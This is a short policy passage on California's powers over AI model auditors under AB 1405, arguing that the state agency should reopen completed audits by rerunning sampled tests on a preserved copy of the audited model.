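California will be able to suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity or misleading reports. It can remove an auditor from the AB 1405 registry after investigating a violation, and members of the public can report misconduct. These powers are useful when someone notices the misconduct. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules because their own state board supervises them.

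A registry is less useful against an auditor who is honest but careless. A developer with a flattering report has no reason to complain, and the public can't see the evidence behind it. Finding such failures takes an overseer that reopens completed audits, as the PCAOB does in financial auditing. The federal draft's licensing scheme could provide one, but California's agency could start sooner by rerunning a random tenth of each auditor's tests on a preserved copy of the model. Legislators should therefore require developers to preserve the exact version the auditor examined and keep it available to the agency.
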